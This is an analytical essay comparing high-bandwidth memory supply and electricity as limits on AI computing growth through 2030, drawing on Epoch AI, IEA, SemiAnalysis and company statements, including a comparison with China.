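Processor wafers were less of a limit, because AI chip designers could get more of them by outbidding phone and PC companies. This is becoming harder. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, uses TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects a more serious shortage of advanced wafers over the next few years.

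Epoch AI's analysis compares the parts of an AI chip with one another, so it can show that memory limited the number of chips, but not whether data centres had enough power to run them all. To compare the two limits, we also need to look at the power problems of the same years.

| Period | Tightest part of chip supply | Signs of a power shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | xAI ran its Memphis site on gas turbines while it waited for the grid |
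| Rest of 2025 | Memory | Microsoft had chips it could not plug in |
| Early 2026 | Memory, with TSMC's processor wafers also sold out | Several cloud companies had late data centres |
| Second half of 2026 | Memory | PJM bought too little generation, and Texas paused new approvals |

### The case for power

The best-known evidence that a company had more chips than power comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In November 2025, the host of the BG2 podcast asked him about a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that there was no chance of a computing glut within two or three years. Nadella replied that the biggest issue was power, and that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said this was already happening at Microsoft and was "not a supply issue of chips", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't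 have enough electricity*.

Nadella was talking about buildings as well as electricity. The difficulty was finishing them fast enough near power. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that the "shells" Nadella wanted are data-centre buildings with power and other infrastructure already in place. Chips would sit idle whether the building or the substation was late. Nadella gave no number of idle chips, so his remark can't show how much computing Microsoft lost.

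In March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that some cloud providers were also missing their promised capacity because of data-centre delays. He named Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Delays at so many companies at once are unlikely to be the fault of one contractor.

Local opposition also blocked or delayed some projects. The IEA cites a count of 20 in the United States in the second quarter of 2025, worth an estimated $98 billion. At $45 billion per gigawatt, that is a little over 2 GW. Power was an indirect cause, because residents objected partly out of fear of higher electricity bills. But many of these sites would not have opened for years, and their developers may have moved the projects elsewhere.

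Buyers have paid extra for power equipment too. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel described people buying gas turbines to resell to developers whose data centres are waiting for power. Reselling is profitable only if some developers would rather pay a premium than wait for the manufacturer.

### The case for chips

Patel is also the best-known advocate of the opposite view, that chips are the main limit. In the March interview, the host suggested that packaging had been the bottleneck a couple of years earlier and power in 2025. Patel agreed that power and data centres had been a major bottleneck, but said the limit was moving back to chips. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one, and Amazon has finished some in eight months.

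Patel's comparison leaves out the power line, which can take far longer than either, so it depends on the claim that developers can avoid waiting for the grid. As alternatives to the grid, Patel lists aircraft engines converted into turbines, truck and ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. Nebius is using ship engines to power a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey. Three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment.

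These alternatives cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Patel estimates that owning and running an Nvidia H100 chip over five years costs about $1.40 an hour. If the price of power doubled, the cost would rise to about $1.50.

A rough calculation supports this. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At $70 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour, and doubling the price would add another 10 cents. Reliable onsite gas, at around $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 for cheap grid power, can raise the hourly cost by about 20 cents, or 14%. AI companies can still bear that, since Patel has seen AI labs pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent H100s for two or three years.

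Developers can afford onsite power, but they may not have been able to get enough of it in time. Only around 2.5 GW of the onsite capacity the IEA tracked by satellite was complete in February 2026. Engines and fuel cells may supply much more by the end of the decade, but they can't have relieved much of the shortage in 2025. Patel's argument is therefore stronger as a forecast than as an account of what had already happened.

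The evidence that chips themselves were scarce is more direct. In late 2025, Google asked TSMC for more capacity to make its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to Patel, TSMC answered that it was sold out and could perhaps offer 5% to 10% more for 2026. Google did not have enough TPUs to fill its data centres, so it had to install Nvidia GPUs as well. If this is right, Google had powered halls before it had the chips it wanted for them. But Patel inferred this partly from wafer orders and other supply-chain data. Google could also still buy Nvidia's chips, so its halls did not necessarily stand empty.

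Patel also argues that chipmakers can no longer make more AI chips by taking factory capacity from other products, such as phones and PCs, as they did for years. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Patel's argument overstates the constraint on processors in 2025, when AI chip designers used only about a tenth of advanced wafers. It is much stronger for HBM, which has no other big group of buyers to outbid.

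### What old chips can show

The price of renting an H100 offers another test, but it can't by itself distinguish a power shortage from a chip shortage. The rent covers electricity, the building and cooling as well as the chip, so it would rise if any of these became scarce.

Whether owners keep their old chips running is better evidence of whether power or chips are scarcer. If power is scarce and new chips are plentiful, the owner of a 10 MW hall full of H100s should replace them, because newer chips do several times as much computing with the same electricity. Patel puts the gain at three to five times for the latest Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. The old chips would lose value quickly, even if the hall became more valuable. If chips are scarce and power is available, owners should keep the H100s and install new chips in other halls.

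Chips seemed scarcer than power in early 2026, when AI labs were signing two- to three-year contracts for H100s. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many older data halls can't cool the newest racks without a costly rebuild, and some owners are bound by contracts. But if power had been by far the scarcer input, more owners would have had good reason to pay for the rebuild.

The amount of new computing also suggests that most chips are being put to use rather than left in warehouses. Patel estimates that the world will add about 30 GW of AI computing in 2026, which is close to the 25 GW a year that HBM production could support according to the estimate cited by the IEA. Both figures are rough and may count different equipment. If they are roughly right, the industry is installing about as many chips as the memory supply allows.

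### What companies said in the second half of 2026

Amazon has been short of computing capacity throughout 2026. In July, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would not be able to meet all its demand that year, even after raising its planned capital spending, and probably would not in 2027 either. By late October, Amazon's cloud business had sold its capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026).

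On 29 October, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That rate comes to about 2.25 million chips a year. If each chip needed as much electricity as an Nvidia Blackwell, Amazon would be adding nearly 5 GW a year, though the real figure is probably lower because many of Amazon's own chips use less power. Amazon was clearly getting large amounts of both chips and electricity, but we can't tell from Jassy's statement which it would have needed more of to go faster.

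*Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that more expensive components, including memory, added $20 billion, or 10%, to Amazon's 2026 spending plan, which had been $200 billion. Using onsite gas instead of grid power adds a similar share to the cost of the 1 GW site in the earlier example. The gas costs about $860 million a year more, or $4.3 billion over the five-year life of the servers, which is roughly 10% of the site's $45 billion cost. Companies are evidently willing to pay similar premiums for memory and for power.

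A developer who pays extra for engines or fuel cells adds to the total supply of power, which can end a local shortage within a year or two. But a company that pays extra for HBM in 2026 mostly takes it from another buyer, because the factories are already running at full capacity. Until new factories open, high HBM prices mainly determine which buyers go without.

Microsoft's situation seems to have changed since Nadella's remarks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that in July 2026 the company was giving chips to Copilot, its AI assistant, ahead of customers of its Azure cloud business. Microsoft would have less reason to ration chips if it had a large stock of uninstalled ones, but late buildings would also force it to ration, because Copilot can use only installed chips.

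Microsoft's spending doesn't show whether power or chip supply was the bigger limit either. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was $45.2 billion, below the forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Late chips, late buildings or a change in the timing of payments can cause such a shortfall. Azure's revenue still grew by 48% in a year, so Microsoft expanded quickly despite whatever limits it faced.

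### Why executives name different shortages

Executives have reasons to emphasise one shortage over another. Investors worry that AI companies are building too much, and a chief executive who complains about a power shortage also tells them that demand exceeds supply. Nadella was answering a question about a possible glut. Jassy's statements about sold-out capacity are similarly reassuring to Amazon's shareholders, who were worried about its spending.

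OpenAI has warned Washington that an "electron gap" with China threatens American leadership in AI, and has urged it to speed up power plant construction. Governments can approve permits faster more easily than they can produce HBM, so an AI company gains more by lobbying about power than about memory. Elon Musk, whose companies sell batteries and solar equipment, has called electricity the key constraint on AI growth.

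Patel's firm sells research on chips, data centres and energy, so its commercial interest doesn't clearly favour either answer. But many of its customers are investors, and a forecast of lasting scarcity is more valuable to them than one of adequate supply.

These interests are a reason to discount executives' forecasts, but they matter less when an executive admits something embarrassing. Nadella gained little by saying that Microsoft had bought expensive chips it couldn't use, so that part of his remark is credible.

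### How both can bind at once

Nadella can be right about Microsoft even if HBM was limiting the world's supply of chips. Suppose company A has chips for 3 GW and power for 2 GW, while company B has chips for 2 GW and power for 3 GW. Together they have enough chips and power for 5 GW, but they can run only 4 GW because A is short of power and B is short of chips.

If company A rents B's spare hall, all 5 GW can run. After that, neither company can grow without more chips and more power. Cloud companies make such deals constantly. Microsoft, for example, uses a Nebius site in New Jersey. The deals take time to arrange, and they fail if the spare hall can't cool the other company's racks or is in a country where the chips aren't allowed.

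Chips are much easier to trade than power. An HBM stack weighs very little for its price, and a manufacturer can fly it anywhere within days, so a shortage soon affects every buyer. Electricity has to come through the local network. A surplus in Norway can't supply a data centre in Virginia, but the owner of the chips can install them in Norway instead. Power can therefore limit the world's AI computing only if it is short everywhere that companies are willing and allowed to build.

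In practice, companies are less flexible about where they build. Patel estimated in March 2026 that more than 70% of AI data centres were in the United States. A shortage in a few American regions can therefore delay a large part of the world's new computing. Moving a project also takes a year or more, because the developer needs new land, permits and fibre connections.

Power shortages have so far mostly delayed AI computing, while chip shortages have reduced it. If companies add 30 GW of chips a year and each chip waits two extra months for power, 5 GW less is running at any given time, but all the chips eventually start work. If HBM production supports only 25 GW of the 30 GW that companies want, the other 5 GW is not built that year, and the gap grows by 5 GW every year the limit remains. After three years, the gap from the HBM limit would be 15 GW, compared with 5 GW from the power delay.

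This is the main reason to think that chips have been the more important limit overall. The conclusion would change if the wait for power had kept growing, or if AI companies had ordered fewer chips because they knew they could not power them. Chips that were never ordered cannot sit idle, so power may have held AI computing back more than the visible evidence suggests. Chip designers tried to stretch their HBM over more chips by putting less in each, which suggests that this effect was small, at least in 2026. They would have had no reason to do so if their customers had run out of power.

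### The comparison with China

China has far more electricity than the United States and far fewer AI chips. It generated about 10,600 TWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). That year, it added more than three times France's total generating capacity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI industries for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as the leader in energy and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors.

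The United States has nevertheless built much more AI computing capacity than China. Since 2022, it has received 72% of the world's new capacity, while China has received about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. For each unit of electricity it generates, the United States has about 17 times as much AI computing capacity as China.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to count the cooling units on its buildings and estimate how much heat they could remove. They found four finished buildings dense enough for AI, with room for 286 MW of computing equipment. Three were already running. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that these contained about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

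Together, these chips do as much computing as about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI sites in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity.

Huawei's chips also provide less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's. Horinger's computers were using an estimated 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips provides about 1,400 per megawatt. If Colossus 2 consists entirely of such racks, its computers need around 800 MW, nearly five times as much as Horinger's. Better chips therefore account for about a factor of three in the gap between the sites, and greater power use for about a factor of five. The American site uses more power, although China is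 the country with spare electricity.

Horinger may even have more power than its installed chips can use. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, which is the reported average for data centres in the surrounding development zone, including those that don't do AI work. On that assumption, the four buildings have room for roughly 70 MW of additional equipment. The empty racks could be due to a shortage of chips or a lack of customers.

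The construction record is ambiguous too. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but did not start operating until about May 2026. A chip shortage could explain part of that delay, but so could the missing cooling equipment, since a crane was still over the building in March. Work on the site began in October 2023 and the first AI building opened about 20 months later, in June 2025, so construction was no faster than at the largest American sites.

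There is better evidence of a chip shortage elsewhere in China. Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Chinese buyers have also turned to smuggled foreign chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the low figure is more than three times the capacity of Horinger.

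Memory is again the main limit on production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives a smaller gap in total computing output, at roughly 25 times. Huawei can presumably still use foreign memory that Chinese companies bought before the American export controls.

Abundant electricity has not been enough for China, which is short of chips largely because export controls keep out foreign chips, HBM and the machines for making them. Power still matters in the United States, where companies can buy all of these and so reach the limits of their grid much sooner. If the controls ended, many of the chips that now wait for power in America could run in China.

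Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by using more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, about five times as many as Nvidia puts in a Blackwell rack. Each chip is only a third as fast, but the system does almost twice as much computing as the rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei can accept the higher electricity use because power is cheap and plentiful. But the design also needs more chips, each with its own HBM, and Huawei is short of these.

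## How much AI computing could chips and power each support by 2030?

At the end of 2025, the world was producing enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for roughly 20 to 30 GW of new AI data centres a year. Developers were adding powered sites at a similar rate in 2026, so whichever grows more slowly will set the limit up to 2030. The limit will probably be memory until about 2028, and power or money after that.

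### From chips to gigawatts

A simple formula converts a number of chips into the power of the site that houses them:

site power = number of AI chips × power per chip × overhead

If each chip needs 2 kW, including its share of the server's power, cooling and electrical losses, a 1 GW site can power 500,000 chips. If each chip has 288 GB of HBM in eight stacks, as Nvidia's B300 does, the site needs 4 million stacks.

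The true figure is probably somewhat above 2 kW per chip. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else, a ratio it took from a data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell racks. *Artificial intelligence* (De Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in the journal *Joule*, puts the rated power of a Blackwell chip at up to 1,000 watts, which gives up to 2.5 kW. The commentary's own ratios give 2.15 kW, because a complete server's rated power is at least 79% above that of its AI chips and an efficient building adds another 20%. But some versions of the B300 are rated at about 1,400 watts, which would mean 3.5 kW by Epoch AI's method.

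At 2.5 kW, a 1 GW site holds 400,000 chips with 3.2 million stacks, or about 115 million GB of HBM.

### How many gigawatts the memory supply can fill

Memory makers do not publish how many gigabytes of HBM they ship, but sales and prices allow an estimate. Epoch AI puts world HBM sales at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of about $45 billion a year. The research firm TrendForce gives a 2026 price of $1.67 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At that price, or $13.36 per gigabyte, annual output would be about 3.35 billion GB. At 115 million GB per gigawatt, that would support 29 GW a year.

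The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | GW per year |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 29 |
| 2.2 kW per chip instead of 2.5 | 26 |
| 3.5 kW per chip | 41 |
| HBM price 25% higher | 23 |
| HBM price 25% lower | 39 |
| 10% of the HBM wasted or used elsewhere | 26 |
| 192 GB per chip instead of 288 | 44 |

If each chip uses more power, the same number of chips needs more gigawatts but provides no more computing. Putting less memory on each chip lets manufacturers make more chips, though each can do less.

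Analysts cited by the IEA estimate the limit at about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Cooling and losses raise that to 28 to 30 GW of site power, very close to the starting case.

The memory limit depends partly on how memory makers divide their wafers between HBM and other products. Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 170,000 DRAM wafers. If OpenAI's reported deals for 900,000 wafers a month equal 40% of world output, the world makes about 27 million wafers a year. Memory for 25 GW of Rubin chips would then take 16% of a year's wafers, and 50 GW would take 31%. AI companies could get more HBM by outbidding phone and PC makers for wafers, but memory makers would also need more equipment to stack and package the chips.

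### An estimate from packaging capacity

De Vries-Gao instead started from the capacity of CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that nearly every leading AI chip goes through. Analysts largely agree on that capacity, while technology companies rarely disclose how much electricity their AI systems use and chip suppliers keep their customers' orders confidential.

De Vries-Gao began with analysts' estimates that TSMC could process 126,500 CoWoS wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia and AMD together used 52% of them in 2023 and 58% in 2024. De Vries-Gao then used the size of each chip package to calculate how many fit on a wafer. For example, a wafer holds 29 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, so the 115,059 wafers assigned to Hopper in 2024 could yield 3.3 million chips.

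Multiplying the number of each type of chip by its rated power gave 3.8 GW for all the chips Nvidia and AMD made in the two years. Including the servers' other components raised this to 6.8 GW. If other companies' chips used power in proportion to their share of CoWoS wafers, the total was 12 GW.

De Vries-Gao assumed that servers run at 65% of full power on average and added 20% for cooling and other losses. This gave an average demand of 5.3 to 9.4 GW, or 46 to 82 TWh over 2025, equal to 11% to 20% of the electricity that all data centres used in 2024. These figures leave out chips made during 2025. Because TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity that year, de Vries-Gao calculated that AI systems could need up to 23 GW by the end of 2025.

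Later figures support the upper end of De Vries-Gao's estimate. If demand rose steadily from 9.4 to 23 GW during 2025, it averaged about 16 GW, or 142 TWh over the year. This is close to the 150 TWh or so that the IEA's forecast implies AI-focused data centres used. The 23 GW figure assumes that servers run at 65% of full power, and at full power it would be 35 GW. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW at full power.

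Comparing the two methods also tests the HBM calculation. De Vries-Gao's 12 GW of servers from 2023 and 2024 would need about 14 GW with cooling. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's 30 GW leaves about 16 GW for 2025. HBM sales in 2025 were $35 billion, enough for 23 GW at the same price. Some of that memory was in chips that designers had not yet finished or sold, and some was lost in production. HBM may also have cost more in 2025 than in 2026, which would mean makers shipped less of it. If the HBM method overestimates by the same proportion for the end of 2025, the 29 GW falls to 20 GW. The projections below use 25 GW a year as a middle value.

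Packaging should allow more than that. Epoch AI expects CoWoS capacity of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Morgan Stanley estimated that one wafer is enough for 14 Blackwell chips, so the chips from a year's output at that rate would use about 42 GW. De Vries-Gao cautiously assumed only seven good chips per wafer because Nvidia and TSMC had trouble with the new process in 2024. At that yield, packaging would support only 21 GW and again be a tighter limit than memory.

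### The next limits on chips: processor wafers and lithography

Patel estimates that 1 GW of Rubin chips also takes about 55,000 processor wafers made with TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, enough for 26 GW if AI companies had received all of them. A year's production at the higher rate of the last quarter would be enough for 32 GW.

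Phones and PCs use many of the same wafers. To make 25 GW of Rubin chips a year, Nvidia would need more than three quarters of the 3-nanometre wafers that were being produced at the end of 2025. Chip designers can't all move to the new process at once unless TSMC expands it quickly or its other customers give up much of their share. Processor wafers could become as scarce as HBM in 2027 or 2028, although designers can keep making older chips on the previous process.

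Patel expects the supply of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through such a machine about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers for one gigawatt need 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to roughly 2 million passes per gigawatt. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so adding one gigawatt of computing a year takes about three and a half machines.

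Patel estimates that ASML will make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. Together with the 250 to 300 already in use, that would bring the total to around 700 by 2030, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. AI companies would get 50 GW a year if they had a quarter of the machines, and 100 GW if they had half.

ASML can't expand much faster because its suppliers are highly specialised. Each machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors and lenses, which the German company Zeiss makes in small numbers. The three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a 1 GW data centre costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could easily afford more. But training the workers and expanding the suppliers would still take too long.

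Patel's calculation doesn't account for lithography machines getting faster, which would raise the limit. Even if they don't, lithography would restrict AI computing before 2030 only if companies could find power and money for more than about 50 GW a year.

### Why the IEA's forecast is far below the queues

In its central forecast, the Base Case, the IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, which is 465 TWh more than in 2025. That increase equals a constant demand of 53 GW throughout the year. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, roughly three times as much as in 2025. This figure matches the overall increase only by coincidence.

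Developers have requested grid connections for 474 GW in Texas, about nine times the 53 GW of growth the IEA projects for the whole world. Part of the gap arises because the IEA figure is average use, while the requests are for maximum capacity. If sites use 60% of their capacity on average, 53 GW of use requires connections for about 88 GW. Duplicate and speculative requests account for much of the rest.

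The IEA also builds its forecast from projected server shipments, so a planned campus counts only if factories can make its servers. In the Base Case, yearly AI chip shipments rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. By then, companies install around 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling. Because the forecast already includes a limit on chips, it can't show how much more power the grid could supply if chips were plentiful.

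The agency has three other cases. In the Headwinds Case, AI spreads more slowly and investment falls. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI services is the same as in the Base Case, but meeting it takes less electricity. In the Lift-Off Case, companies adopt AI faster, and chipmakers and grid operators overcome their bottlenecks.

In the IEA's original 2025 version of the Lift-Off Case, data centres' electricity consumption tripled by 2030 to around 1,250 TWh, about 300 TWh more than in the Base Case. The difference is equal to 34 GW running all year. In April 2026, the IEA moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case for the next few years. Spending and project pipelines had grown, but so had local opposition to data centres and the shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections. HBM output through 2027 was about enough for the Base Case, so the world could not build much faster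 even if demand was higher. The IEA expects the shortages to ease after 2030, leaving more room for rapid growth.

Grid delays could also hold back growth. In 2025 the IEA considered 20% of planned capacity at risk of delay. If the same share of the growth were delayed, the affected sites would account for 93 TWh, or about 11 GW running all year. The Base Case figure of 950 TWh already allows for bottlenecks in energy supply, so the 93 TWh should not be subtracted from it. A site that opens in 2031 instead of 2029 also still adds to AI computing, only later.

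### Which supply can still grow before 2030?

The table shows when each input would be ready if a company ordered or started it in January 2027. The times for data centres and processor factories come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and the others from the IEA.

| Input | Lead time (years) | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 | 2028–2029 |
| Major upgrade of a processor factory | 2 | 2029 |
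| New memory factory | About 2 | 2029 |
| Large transformer | 2–3 | 2029–2030 |
| New advanced processor factory | 4–5 | 2031–2032 |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 | 2032 |
| Grid connection in a congested area | 5–10 | 2032–2037 |
| New high-voltage line | 7 or more | 2034 or later |

Memory makers can still add to the supply for 2030 with factories they have not yet started, but any new power line or large turbine that helps by then must already be on order. Developers can make up for part of the power shortage with non-firm connections, smaller generators and better use of existing lines. Even so, they have less time to fix it than memory makers have to fix the memory shortage.

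Forecasters disagree on when memory supply will catch up with demand. SK Hynix's chief executive said in July that the shortage would be worst in 2027 and last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Micron expects the market to tighten through 2028 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The Chinese consultancy Sigmaintell, which does not sell memory, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and says sales could fall in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). Some investors fear a glut even earlier (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

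A rough projection can compare memory and power as limits on AI computing. It starts from the 30 GW that all AI chips sold through 2025 would need and does not subtract old chips as they are retired.

| AI capacity at the end of 2030 (GW) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory allows | 155 | 183 | 235 |
| Power allows | 105 | 155 | 199 |

In the memory scenarios, HBM supply can equip 25 GW of AI computing in 2026, and that amount then grows by 0%, 10% or 25% a year. These rates are lower than the likely growth in HBM output because new chips use more memory per kilowatt. An H100 has 47 GB per kilowatt (80 GB and about 1.7 kW), while a B300 has 115 GB per kilowatt. If memory per kilowatt rises by 20% a year, makers have to raise output by 32% a year to equip 10% more gigawatts each year.

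The low case for power uses forecasts from early 2025 that American data centres would add up to 65 GW through 2029, or 13 GW a year. If the United States has 70% of the world total, this is about 19 GW a year worldwide, and a 20% delay reduces it to 15 GW. In the middle case, developers add 25 GW every year. In the high case, annual additions start at 25 GW and grow by 15% a year.

Power is the tighter limit in each column, but memory would be the tighter limit if its supply stayed flat while power additions grew. The starting value for power is also uncertain. Patel expected the world to add about 30 GW of AI computing in 2026, but memory was limiting the number of chips, so developers might have found power for more than that.

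Memory will probably remain the tighter limit through 2027, but power is more likely to be in 2029 and 2030, especially in the United States. The change could come later if chip designers keep putting more memory on each chip, or if fuel cells, engines and flexible connections add much more power than the middle case assumes.

### Can companies pay for it?

The IEA estimates that its forecast requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year. At $45 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 87 GW of AI data centres, or 17 GW a year, though some of the money will go to conventional data centres. The middle case for memory adds about 153 GW, which would cost $6.9 trillion.

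Leading cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than the year before. If they kept spending at that level until 2030, and most of it went to data centres, they would provide nearly all of the IEA's total. To use all the memory in the middle case, they and other investors would have to spend about twice the 2026 amount each year on average.

Big technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly from their own earnings. In 2026, capital spending will use almost all the cash their businesses generate, according to the IEA, so any further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. AI companies borrowed around $200 billion in 2025. Investors have become more cautious. Smaller AI cloud companies more than doubled in market value between March and October 2025, then lost nearly all of those gains by February 2026.

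Higher memory prices add little to the total cost. TrendForce expects HBM to rise to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, as Sean reports. The 288 GB in each chip would then cost about $8,500 instead of $3,850. For a 1 GW site with 400,000 chips, that would add $1.9 billion, or about 4% of the total cost.

Investors may also slow the build-out by waiting for results. Epoch AI argues that they will expand in steps, checking the returns each time, rather than commit trillions of dollars at once. Larger steps take longer because they require new power plants and chip factories as well as data centres. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. On the earlier trend, a single company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing by about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The estimate is speculative, and companies can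 shorten the wait by starting permits and ordering equipment before they have all the money.

A funding shortage would also take effect much faster than the physical limits. If lenders cut lending in 2028, companies could cancel chip orders within months, while memory factories and power plants already under construction would still open. The shortages of memory and power could then become surpluses.

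### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has held up

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined how large a single training run could become by the end of the decade. The computing used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 5,000 times as many as it took to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

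Meta had trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler number formats to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times as large would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW.

The study found that a single campus could probably have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. A developer that spread its training over several American sites could use 2 to 45 GW. Chip production would allow one developer to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s (range 20 million to 400 million) for a training run. Epoch AI concluded that a run of the expected size was feasible and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

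The campus estimate looks sound, since several sites of around a gigawatt were under construction in 2026. Epoch AI's national estimate of about 30 GW of AI capacity by 2030 was much too low, partly because it relied on utilities' cautious forecasts. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW. If 70% of them went to the United States, the country had bought chips needing about 21 GW only 16 months after the study appeared.

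The study correctly identified packaging and HBM as bigger constraints on chip production than processor wafers. It also predicted that power would be the first limit on a single developer's largest training run. Power has not been the first limit on the world's AI computing so far, but a company that needs several gigawatts for one project can run out of suitable sites even when the industry as a whole is short of chips.

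Epoch AI now gives more weight to chip supply, and expects memory to be the limit through 2027. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The two companies can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world adds chips.

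### What slower growth would do to forecasts of AI computing

The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of 20 million H100s. The table shows how far it could grow by the end of 2030 if each gigawatt added in 2026 provides as much computing as a million H100s and computing per watt then improves by 28% a year, the long-run rate in Epoch AI's 2024 study.

| New AI capacity | Stock at the end of 2030 (million H100s) | Average growth per year |
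|---|---|---|
| 15 GW every year | 150 | 1.5 times |
| 25 GW every year | 240 | 1.6 times |
| 25 GW in 2026, then 25% more each year | 415 | 1.8 times |
| Enough to triple the stock every year | 4,900 | 3 times |

To triple the stock again in 2030, companies would need about 1,200 GW of new sites that year, nearly the capacity of all American power plants. If the world instead adds 25 GW a year, a forecast that extends the growth of 2025 will be about 20 times too high by 2030.

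More careful forecasts already include a slowdown. AI Futures Project's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At the end of 2025, the stock was on course to reach that figure. But if the same rate continued to 2030, the total would reach 1.15 billion, almost five times the result with 25 GW a year.

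Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI in Europe, builds on that work and projects about 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2031. In the forecast, yearly growth slows from 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because the number of EUV machines is limited. To reach 370 GW from 30 GW at the start of 2026, the world would have to add an average of 57 GW a year, more than twice what HBM output could support at the end of 2025. If companies add 25 GW in 2026, additions would then have to grow by about a third each year, which is possible only if memory, power and investment all expand quickly.

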